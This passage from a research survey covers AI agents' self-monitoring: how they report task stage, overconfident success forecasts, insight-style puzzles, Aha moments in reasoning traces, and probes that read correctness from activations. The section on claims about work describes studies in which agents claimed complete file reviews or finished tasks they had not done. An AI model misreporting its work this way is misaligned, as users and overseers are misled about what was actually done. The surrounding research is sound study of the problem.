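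The researchers counted it as a failure when the model acted without checking with the user, because the instructions told it to check first. That may be a fair criticism of an assistant, but a model that notifies the participants without asking probably remembers that they need to be notified.

Telling a model the true stage directly tests whether it misreports out of ignorance, since a model that had only lost track should then report correctly. In the six models with a clear gap between unfinished and finished tasks, telling them the stage closed at most about a sixth of the gap. Most of the failures in the scripted test were therefore failures to report the stage correctly rather than failures to keep track of it.

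A follow-up with three models seems to give this only weak support. The researchers took replies that had left out the tag and asked the models, in a separate request, which stage the task was at. The right answer was always "still gathering information". The models gave it 98% of the time, but a model that gave that answer to everything would have scored 100%.

Wrong reports were much harder to correct. In another set of cases, six models had already said that an unfinished task was complete. The researchers asked them 820 times what stage the task had reached, and they always answered that it was complete. Even after the researchers deleted the earlier report from the text, at most 0.6% of any model's answers were correct, which a formatting problem can't explain.

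The models may have understood "complete" differently, though. In a further experiment with nine models, the researchers removed the tool needed for the last step and said that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%. A model might reasonably have meant that it had nothing left to do itself, but a user who read "complete" would think the participants had been told.

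Which of the two kinds of failure is more common depends on the setting. In the scripted test, most failures were missing reports and premature actions. In the phone conversations, at least 94% of the mid-task errors made by GPT-4.1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were valid tags that named the wrong stage, so formatting errors explain very little of their poor scores there.

### Claims about work that the agent did not do

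An agent can also misreport facts that are recorded in its own context, the text the model can see as it works. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review sets of files, such as a company's billing code or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to say how they had scoped the review. They then compared each final report with the log of what the agent had read. They counted a file as opened if even one distinctive line from it appeared in the log.

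The twelve models tested were Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5; GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol; Grok 4.6; Gemini 3.1 Pro; GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash; DeepSeek-V4-Flash; and Qwen3.8-27B. The agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs the report was misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files.

Models' reports were misleading in different ways. When Claude Fable 5 had skipped files, its reports claimed a complete review 74% of the time and merely failed to mention the skipped files 2% of the time. Grok 4.6's reports made the false claim 10% of the time and merely failed to mention the skipped files 66% of the time. Agents that made false claims also did worse reviews, missing 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file.

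These misreports are harder to attribute to ignorance than a wrong forecast is, because the agent's context included a record of which files it had opened. But the model may not have used that record when writing the report, and Smyth and colleagues draw no conclusion about intent. They suggest that training may reward reports that look complete without checking whether the work was done. They made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so it is probably less common in everyday work than in their tests.

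Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a similar problem on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps. Agents that explicitly announce when they have finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. These false claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents explored very little before announcing that they had finished.

### Forecasts of success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them were overconfident, but most did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they could solve than to the ones they couldn't.

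*Blind Spots* (2026) reports the same overconfidence in agents before they attempt command-line tasks. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24, and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41.

Barkan and colleagues tested whether an agent's forecasts improve as it sees more of the problem. They used 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a real fault in a software project, and asked for a new forecast after every action. They ran five versions of OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning) and five versions of Claude models, including Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5.

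Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked, and every Sonnet model became more overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking their successes above their failures after submitting an answer than at the first step. The models set to reason at length were no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' forecasts rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. The forecasts therefore separated the two groups better at first, but later separated them worse than at the start, as confidence on the failed tasks caught up. The slow rise on failed tasks resembles the gradual rise in warmth that Metcalfe found before wrong answers, although the Sonnet curves are averages over many tasks.

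### Doubt that carries no information

In another group of models, confidence fell as the work went on. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 harder programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second copy of the same model, which had not done the work itself, estimated the chance of success at different points. The table gives the average estimates.

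| When the estimate was made | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway through | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, when asked to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

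The estimates fell during the work, but they fell by about the same amount whether the agent went on to succeed or fail. Halfway through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was only ten points too high, but its AUROC was 0.52, so its estimates barely distinguished the attempts that would succeed from those that would fail.

The doubt disappeared when the second copy saw the finished code. Gemini 3 Pro estimated a 77% chance of success when the true rate was 22%. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewer. In one case, a reviewer gave an 85% chance of success to a one-line fix that failed. The fix was meant to make a library website display an extra identifier. Another reviewer, which the researchers had told to look for bugs, noticed that a later part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and gave the fix a 25% chance.

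Asking the models to look for bugs lowered the estimates of all three. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by about 11 points for good code and 12 for bad code, so the request lowered them without making them better at separating good code from bad. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad code, as they should in a useful review, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. Because Gemini 3 Pro had only 22 successes and Claude Opus 4.5 only 27, the study's evidence of overconfidence is much stronger than its comparison of ways of asking.

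### Why halfway is a bad time to ask

Forecasts can be poor because the outcome is still undecided. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had agents running on Qwen3.5-27B, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and state their confidence at every step. At the end, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, the AUROC was no higher than 0.60 for stated confidence or for any of the statistics calculated from the models' word probabilities.

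The researchers attribute this to agents repeatedly changing direction. In one example, an agent had to find a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for the laureate, and then for both together, which led to the answer. Its confidence during the first search applied to an approach it soon dropped. On the hardest set of web questions, the researchers detected an average of 8.5 such changes per attempt.

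Simon and Newell's test of progress has the same weakness. After an agent's last change of direction, confidence did start to predict the outcome, but nobody can tell that a change was the last one until the attempt is over.

Forecasts were better on command-line tasks, where AUROCs at the halfway point ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested (GLM-4.7 and the two Qwen models). Li and colleagues point out that an agent that has altered files can't drop an approach as freely as one that has only read web pages. Agents did change direction less often on command-line tasks, which supports this explanation, but the two kinds of task also differ in many other ways.

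### Current progress and the final outcome

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedMonitor*, asked for both kinds of statement during the same tasks. Their agents carried out 100 household jobs in a simulated home, such as finding bread and eating it. At each step, the model listed which of the task's requirements it had met so far and which it expected to meet by the end. It also said whether its last action had helped, and gave its confidence in each statement. The simulator held the correct answers. It also occasionally disrupted the task, for example by making the agent drop something it was holding.

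The eight models were GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6 Pro. All eight models' forecasts began close to complete success and fell towards the actual result, but were still too high at the end. Their reports of current progress became less accurate, and late in the task they overstated the share of requirements met by 11 to 22 percentage points.

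This makes sense because an agent has met almost none of the requirements at the start, so "nothing yet" is usually correct. Later, to report its progress accurately, it has to check which actions worked and whether earlier results still hold. Forecasting becomes easier over the same period because fewer things can still go wrong.

The models often counted activity as progress. One was supposed to eat bread but ate an aubergine, and reported progress with 96% confidence. In a different kind of error, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash picked up a mop and the simulator made it drop it, but the model reported with 99% confidence that nothing had changed. Such mistakes also affected forecasts. When models kept the same forecast after a false report of progress, they became more confident in it, though less so than after real progress.

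These overstatements contrast with the errors in the phone conversations, where most wrong tags understated progress. Gemini 3.8 Flash was tested in both studies and erred in both directions, so a user can't correct for the problem by assuming that every agent exaggerates. The tests differ in many ways, including how much reasoning the model could do and whether actions sometimes failed silently.

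### Correcting a biased estimate

The main reply to this evidence is that an overconfident agent may still rank its tasks correctly. If an agent reports 90% confidence on tasks that it completes half the time and 70% on tasks that it completes a fifth of the time, anyone with a record of its past results can read 90% as 50% and 70% as 20%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that three ways of prompting agents for their confidence gave scores that were useful for ranking but too high to use as probabilities without correction.

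Yang and colleagues corrected their models' confidence with a formula that has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

corrected confidence = σ(a × logit(q) + b)

Here q is the stated confidence, logit(q) is the natural logarithm of q / (1 − q), and σ turns the result back into a probability. For instance, if a is 1 and b is −2, 90% becomes 55% and 70% becomes 24%. When a is positive, the order of the scores stays the same, so the AUROC does not change.

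They chose a and b using some of the tasks and tested the correction on the others. The table shows the results for forecasts made during the work. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points, with the forecasts sorted into ten bands.

| Model | AUROC | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.81 | 34.8 | 5.6 |
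| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.75 | 9.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.80 | 27.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.73 | 15.4 | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 18.7 | 8.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.73 | 44.5 | 7.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0.74 | 43.5 | 8.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6 Pro | 0.76 | 33.0 | 4.0 |

GPT-6 Luna had one of the larger errors before correction and ranked its forecasts best. GPT-6.1 Terra had the smallest error but ranked its forecasts only about as well as most of the others. The AUROCs may slightly overstate how well all the models rank their forecasts, because they combine easy and hard tasks, and a model can score well just by being more confident about waving than about cleaning a floor.

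Correction can calibrate a model's confidence without making it useful for telling success from failure. When Gemini 3.8 Flash judged whether its last action had helped, its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Correction cut its calibration error from 20.4 points to 0.03 by giving nearly the same confidence to every judgement. Kaddour and colleagues reduced the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's post-task estimates to about one point, but the estimates' AUROC was still 0.58. The reply therefore holds for the household forecasts but does little for web research at the halfway point, where confidence ranks attempts poorly to begin with.

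Correcting the bias can improve decisions even when the ranking is only fair. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming jobs, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. Each model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its losses to turn down about half of the jobs, and its profits rose, although it got no better at ranking them. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost every job and roughly broke even.

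A correction also has to work on new tasks. In *Blind Spots*, each model's overconfidence grew by only two or three points between the easier set of tasks and the harder one, which is encouraging. But both sets consisted of command-line tasks, and a correction learned on them might be badly wrong for web research.

### Whether newer models are better

The phone conversations provide the clearest evidence of improvement. Across four successive OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Astra, accuracy partway through a task rose with each model. Accuracy after finishing fell over the same range, although some of that fall seems to be due to caution.

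Other studies give less reason to expect steady improvement. Barkan and colleagues found that more capable Claude models made better forecasts before short programming tasks, but found no such trend in the GPT or Llama models. Smyth and colleagues found that, within the Claude and GPT families, more capable models were about as likely as weaker ones to give a misleading report once they had skipped files. In the simulated home, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged its progress more accurately than Claude Sonnet 5.5, nominally the stronger model.

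Training models directly on their forecasts may help more. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained agents so that the confidence they stated at each step matched whether the task eventually succeeded. In text-based games and a simulated online shop, this turned a weak agent's confidence into a reliable early signal of whether it would succeed. A program can score every attempt in these environments. The same training would be much harder on work whose success people can't readily check.

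## Whether models have moments of insight

Metcalfe's distrust of warmth is based on a contrast between insight problems and step-by-step ones such as algebra. Applying this to language models assumes that the same contrast holds for them. It may not, because psychologists chose insight problems for the way they block people, and a model might get stuck on different problems or for different reasons.

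### Remote associates problems

*Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did "surprisingly poorly" on remote associates problems, even with a worked example (fountain, baking and pop, which all go with soda). Scores are now much higher. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues gave about 55 models 30 problems from a set that psychologists published in 2003. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each solved 28 and GPT-4.1 solved 29, while the tiny Llama 3.2 1B solved none. *CREATE* (2026) describes the test as saturated for the best models, meaning that it is too easy for them to show which is better.

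The exact scores depend heavily on which problems researchers use and how they ask them. GPT-4.1-mini solved 80% of Schapiro and colleagues' 30 problems but only 48% of the 212 in *CREATE*. GPT-5-mini solved 97% of the first set and 86% of the second.

Many of the answers are probably in the training data. The problem "cottage, swiss, cake" appears with its answer, cheese, in both of these papers, and *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) uses it as an example in a prompt. A model that has read the answer often enough can produce it without looking for a link. Schapiro and colleagues warn that such leaks may spoil these tests. They also found that remote associates scores mostly track general ability. The scores correlated at 0.62 with users' ratings of the models' creative writing, but the correlation fell to 0.15 once the researchers controlled for results on MMLU-Pro, a broad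 exam.

Newly written puzzles are a better test. For *The Shared Word* (2026), van Noord and Voors wrote 222 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to different meanings of one word, and tested people and models on 200 of them. In one, the clues describe a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. The answer is *advocaat*, which is the coach's surname, a drink similar to eggnog and the Dutch word for lawyer.

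| Solver | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Native speakers, on average | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B, the best open-weight model tested | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, without reasoning | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, with maximum reasoning | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without reasoning | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with maximum reasoning | 89% |

Memory may help even here. Van Noord and Voors took their clues from Dutch Wikipedia pages that list a word's meanings, then rewrote them. When they gave a simple keyword-search program the Wikipedia descriptions for 2,087 candidate words, it picked the right word 69% of the time. A model that remembered those pages well could solve many of the puzzles by matching descriptions. The researchers reply that having seen Wikipedia is not enough, because every open-weight model scored below 40%.

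Thinking aloud tends to hinder insight in people, but the two GPT-5.6 models gained 19 and 25 percentage points from writing out their reasoning. Writing probably helps because it lets a model propose a word, check it against each clue and try another. If so, these models solve the puzzles partly step by step, whereas people often solve them through sudden insight.

Models sometimes get stuck, as people do. The better of the two people who attempted all 200 puzzles left 47 blank because no answer seemed good enough. GPT-5.6 Sol left seven blank in the run that the researchers examined, and Luna left 17. The models had reached their token limit, mostly while repeating the same few answers. These loops resemble the impasse that people reach before an insight, but they may occur simply because repetition in a text makes further repetition more probable.

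### Misleading associations

Remote associates problems are hard for people partly because a close association, such as "power outage", gets in the way. Word-grouping puzzles include such misleading associations on purpose. In Connections, a daily puzzle in the *New York Times*, the player sorts 16 words into four groups of four, and some words seem to fit more than one group. For example, "perfect" might belong with words for good condition or with words that can come before "square".

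Early models were bad at these puzzles. When Lech Mazur, a software entrepreneur, first tested models on 267 Connections puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored highest, at 31.0, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.2. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) used similar puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, and its title attributes the models' difficulty to misleading associations. These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of what models can do now.

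*Think Globally, Group Locally* (2025) isolates the effect of the red herrings more directly by comparing real Connections puzzles with shuffled ones, which combine groups taken at random from different puzzles. Models did worse on the real puzzles, probably because of the overlap that the setters had built in, which was the only difference.

A drop in score could mean that models become fixated as people do, when a person keeps returning to the same wrong idea even after rejecting it. But overlap also gives any solver more groupings to rule out, which could lower the score without fixation. A program that tried every grouping in order would take longer to find the right one, although nothing could mislead it.

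A misleading association such as "power outage" does little harm to a model that tries many other words anyway. A person solving a puzzle with 16 words can keep only a few possible groups in mind, whereas a model can write them all down. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) notes that many models without a reasoning mode produce extremely long lists of possible categories on word puzzles. *Artifact Distillation* (2026) gives a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, written rules to choose from. In 45% of its Connections runs, the model chose a rule to test all possible groupings before committing to one.

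Other puzzles may be harder for models than for people for reasons unrelated to wrong associations. Models process text as tokens, so they don't directly get the information needed for puzzles that depend on spelling, sound or the shape of a written character. People, including children, have an advantage with puns because they can hear how the words sound.

To some extent, people and models fail on the same puzzles, but this doesn't necessarily mean they face the same obstacles. With maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95% of the Dutch puzzles that all three people answered correctly and 73% of those that nobody did. But van Noord and Voors also found that puzzles with common words as answers were easier for both, which could explain much of the agreement, since a rare word is hard to think of even when no wrong word is in the way.

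### Japanese riddles

In *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models on *nazonazo*, the riddles that Japanese children tell each other. A well-known example is "Which *pan* can't you eat?" *Pan* means bread, and the answer is *furaipan*, a frying pan. Other riddles depend on reading numbers as syllables or taking a written character apart. The researchers chose these riddles because the solver usually has to drop the obvious reading and find another, which is how many psychologists describe insight.

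They collected 201 riddles and gave them to 38 models released between 2023 and 2025, without web access. 126 people also each attempted 20 riddles from a set of 120. On that set, people averaged 52.9%, reasoning models 17.6% and other models 7.6%. But GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored within the margin of error around the human average (46.6% to 59.2%). The low averages therefore describe models that are now more than a year old.

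The instructions may partly explain the gap between the two groups of models, because they told every model to write only its answer. Reasoning models could still work through a riddle in their traces, but the others had no place to write out their reasoning. In a separate experiment, examples that included the reasoning raised the accuracy of all four models tested, though the gain was statistically significant for only two.

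The human average is also less reliable than it looks. People's scores clustered at 0 and 20 out of 20. Mizumoto and colleagues regard this as consistent with insight being sudden, but a person who solved each riddle either suddenly or not at all would still be expected to get some right and some wrong. The riddles came from a public website and people took the test online, so some may have known the answers or looked them up, and others may not have tried.

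### Right answers that models drop

Mizumoto and colleagues counted verification failures in the four models whose traces they could use. In these failures, a model writes the correct answer but then rejects it. Given power, shoe and radish, for example, a model might write "horse", decide that "radish horse" isn't a word, and answer "house".

| Model | Wrong answers | Verification failures | Share of wrong answers |
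|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 122 | 48 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 48 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140 | 35 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 172 | 9 | 5% |

If these figures are right, some models could have avoided a quarter or more of their mistakes by recognising correct answers they had already written. The researchers call this a "metacognitive bottleneck", because the models seem to have trouble judging ideas rather than producing them.

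However, a program counted these cases by searching for the text of the right answer anywhere in the trace before the final line, so a passing mention counts as a found solution. If the answer is "horse", a trace that rules out "animals such as dogs and horses" counts as a verification failure, even though the model never considered horse as the answer. Written Japanese also has no spaces between words, so a short answer could match part of a longer word.

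Mizumoto and colleagues call their count a lower bound, because the program misses right answers that the model phrased differently. But the program also overcounts, and nobody can say which error is larger without reading the traces. The same kind of text matching made mistakes in both directions on the final answers, which the researchers also scored with a fuller method. It counted 29 right answers for Gemini instead of 22, and 42 for DeepSeek-R1 instead of 46.

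The differences between models are especially doubtful. Gemini reasoned in English on 94% of the riddles, and a search for Japanese text will often miss an answer that a model considered in English. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in Japanese, and Grok 4 did so on most riddles. Gemini's low rate may therefore reflect the language of its traces more than any skill at recognising a right answer.

Even so, the researchers also found clear cases, in more than one model, where the model explicitly proposes the right answer in its trace and then moves on. These cases establish that verification failure happens, though how often is still uncertain.

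Some traces had the opposite fault, which Mizumoto and colleagues compare to false insight. The model came up with a new but wrong reading of the riddle, wrote about it with apparent confidence and considered no others, much as Grimmer's students saw "gardener" in "endanger". The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is loose. A confident sentence in a trace is evidence only that the model wrote confidently, and it might have written the same way about an answer it had reached in slow, ordinary steps.

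### Looking for Aha moments in traces

The best-known evidence for insight in models comes from traces in which a model stops, writes something like "Wait, let's re-evaluate", and then finds the right answer. The DeepSeek-R1 paper drew attention to examples like this. But a few examples can't show whether changing course usually helps, because people are less likely to share traces in which a model changed course and got the answer wrong.

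d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, set out to measure this. They trained small models on three kinds of problem and saved copies, called checkpoints, as training went on. The problems were cryptic crossword clues, the competition maths of MATH-500, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one car. GPT-4o read the traces and labelled "shifts", where the model dropped one strategy for another. By their definition, an Aha moment occurs on a given problem at checkpoint k if three conditions hold:

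- at every earlier checkpoint, the chance of solving the problem was below a threshold δ₁
- at every earlier checkpoint, the chance of a shift was below a threshold δ₂
- at checkpoint k, P(right | shift) − P(right) > δ₃

The criterion is met when the model used to fail on a problem and seldom changed course, but its attempts with a change of course now succeed more often than its attempts in general. This is stricter than checking whether a trace contains the word "wait". It is still quite different from a human Aha experience, because it compares many attempts across training and can't show when the answer came in any one attempt.

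Of more than a million traces, 6.3% contained a shift, and only 1.8% of samples met the full definition in the pooled results. Most of the traces came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Training raised its accuracy by only four percentage points on maths, two on crosswords and almost none on Rush Hour. Because it learned to solve so few new problems, researchers had few chances to observe an insight.

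### Whether changing course helps

For that model, traces with a shift were right 2.6% of the time and traces without one 16.4%. This comparison is misleading because the first figure is low mainly due to the mix of tasks. About 83% of the shifts came from Rush Hour, a puzzle the model almost never solved, with or without a shift. The separate results for each task are more useful.

| Problems | Traces with a shift | Right with a shift | Right without |
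|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| MATH-500 | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Shifts went with many more errors on maths, but seemingly with fewer on crosswords. The crossword result is interesting because a cryptic clue often has to be read in a new way. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same clue, the advantage could easily have been chance. In another analysis in the same paper, of the same number of crossword traces, those with a shift did six points worse, so the crossword data don't support much of a conclusion either way.

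Some of the difference on maths arises because models change course more often on hard problems. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem, the gap shrank from 18 points to about eight. A model may also change course because its attempt is already going badly, so the remaining gap doesn't show that changing course does harm. Similarly, drivers who turn round are more likely than others to arrive late, even when turning round was the right decision.

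The pattern on maths was similar in larger models. Qwen2.5-7B was right 28% of the time with a shift and 66% without, and GPT-4o was right 34% of the time with a shift and 66% without. The results for DeepSeek-R1, the model that prompted the claims about Aha moments, are hard to use because the paper gives the model's rate of shifts as 5.0% in one place and no more than 0.25% in another. It also describes the number of shifts as extremely small. The study is therefore good evidence about small models, with some support from GPT-4o, but it leaves the original claim about a large reasoning model mostly untested.

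### Prompting a second look

A shift might be more useful when the model is unsure. To measure uncertainty, the researchers calculated the entropy of the model's prediction at each token:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum runs over all of them. H is near zero when one token is almost certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Averaging H over a trace gives a rough measure of how unsure the model was. In the most uncertain fifth of the maths traces, those with a shift were still seven points less accurate than those without one, so spontaneous changes of course did not help there either.

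The researchers then prompted the model to reconsider. After each first attempt, they ran it again with added text: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. This gain is measured across all 320,000 pairs of attempts, including the confident ones, although the paper's introduction ties it to high uncertainty. The researchers report that the gains were larger when the first attempt had been uncertain.

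They also give the number of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Dividing the first number by the number of wrong first attempts, and the second by the number of right first attempts, shows how the gain came about.

| | Crosswords | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the first attempt | 9.7% | 32.2% |
| Right after the prompt to reconsider | 10.2% | 40.6% |
| Wrong answers that became right | 7% | 23% |
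| Right answers that became wrong | 62% | 23% |

When the model reconsidered its answers to maths problems, it corrected wrong answers and spoiled right ones at the same rate. Accuracy rose only because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would fall to about 66%. A better model would probably have better rates, but the example shows why it makes sense to ask for reconsideration only when the model is uncertain. Wrong answers are likely to be more common among uncertain attempts, so reconsidering those should correct more answers and spoil fewer.

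The experiment doesn't show why the second attempt did better. The gain isn't just luck, because sampling again from the same prompt would, on average, make as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. But the researchers asked the model to reconsider in every sentence they tried adding. A neutral sentence that led to as much extra work might have had the same effect.

### Real changes of mind

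These results seem to conflict with the probe studies, in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked more often when its answer was unsettled, and the backtracking sometimes accompanied a real change in the answer it favoured. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of instability and not a way for models to correct themselves.

The two findings are mostly compatible. A probe can detect that a model has moved from one answer to another, but the new answer may be worse. A model's internal answer could change every time it writes "wait" without any gain in accuracy. Instability and real changes of answer may even be the same events, since a model with no firm answer will tend both to switch and to be wrong.

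The studies also differed in which models they tested and what they counted. Boppana and colleagues counted expressions of doubt and backtracking in very large models, including the full DeepSeek-R1, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro mostly counted changes of strategy in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A small model may detect an error but be unable to correct it, whereas a larger one might do both.

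Researchers could test this more directly by making the model answer just before and just after each shift and checking both answers against the answer key. That would show which shifts turned a wrong answer into a right one and which did the reverse, which comparing final scores can't show.

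## Whether a model can tell a right answer from a wrong or lucky one

Changing course helps a model only if it tends to leave wrong answers for right ones, so something in the model must distinguish the two. Kadavath and colleagues reported early evidence of this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They asked a model whether a proposed answer to a question was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence. According to Welch and colleagues, the study showed that models can estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. Those models did not write long reasoning traces, and researchers have since looked for the same information in models that do.

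### Reading correctness from activations

A long trace often reaches several answers before the final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each trace wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Another model extracted the answer from each part and checked it against the true one. The researchers then trained a probe to predict, from the activations at the end of each part, whether that part's answer was right.

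Most of the probes had AUROCs above 0.7 on the kind of problem they were trained on, and one exceeded 0.9 on AIME maths problems. The probes also worked before the answer appeared. With an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH problems, accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through an attempt, about 69% at halfway, and peaked at 79% at the end. The small rise between a tenth of the way and halfway looks a little like Metcalfe's warmth ratings, but it is an average over many attempts.

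The researchers also tested each probe on problems unlike its training set. The table gives AUROCs for the same 8-billion-parameter model. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and KnowLogic contains multiple-choice logic questions.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

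The maths probes did poorly on logic, but the probe trained on logic did too, so the logic questions probably gave a weak signal. The logic probe ranked maths answers fairly well, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with average errors of 17 to 31 percentage points on the three maths sets. Someone could still use it to rank maths answers, but would have to recalibrate its probabilities.

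Newer tests show that how well a probe transfers to new questions depends on the model and on which task the probe was trained on. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) measures how far a probe beats always guessing the more common outcome. In a small Llama model, this advantage fell only from 18.9 percentage points to 15.2 when the probe was tested on a new set of questions. In small Gemma and Qwen models, the transferred probes did worse on average than the simple guess. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes probes that predict the result when a model verifies its own answer. A probe trained on a sentence-inference task had an AUROC of 0.93 on trivia questions, but one trained on trivia scored only 0.59 on the inference task.

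The broadest test, in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used probes that pick out activations from which a model can recover the right answer. They beat chance in 587 of 600 pairs of tasks, but rarely by much. When the probes were transferred between different types of reasoning, the average AUROC was 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.62 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and transfer to and from arithmetic was even weaker. Many tasks do seem to share some signal, but it is too faint to rely on without testing the probe on the new task.

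### Easy questions and right answers

A confidence score can predict success just by separating easy questions from hard ones. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model attempts two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times and the second right once. Suppose every attempt at the first question scores 1 and every attempt at the second scores 0. The AUROC over all 20 attempts is high, at 0.9, but for either question alone it is 0.5, because every attempt at that question gets the same score, right or wrong.

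Zhou and colleagues tested four versions of a score based on how strongly a model favours its most probable next tokens, averaged over the whole response. They used five models from the Qwen3, GPT-OSS and Gemma 4 families on hard maths and science questions. For every model, all four versions were better at identifying questions the model would usually get right than at picking out the right attempts at a single question. For GPT-OSS-20B, they were close to chance at the second task. Information about the question's difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about whether the attempt was right came mostly near the end.

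An early reading of this kind therefore mostly reflects how easy the question is. It also depends on style, because models predict digits, symbols and punctuation with higher confidence than ordinary words. A response full of formulas tends to score higher, whether or not the formulas are right.

Asking a model how confident it is seems to work better than averaging its word probabilities. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compares right and wrong attempts only within groups of equal difficulty, across nine sets of tasks and four models. Stated confidence still separates the two with an average AUROC of 0.74, so it carries information about the attempt itself, even where the average word probability carries little.

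A probe may also be picking up features that any reader of the trace could see. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested this with two Qwen3 models on hard maths problems by comparing a probe with a simple classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were. The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models, and the text classifier's was 0.78 and 0.77. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was smaller than the 0.05 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a real gain from reading activations.

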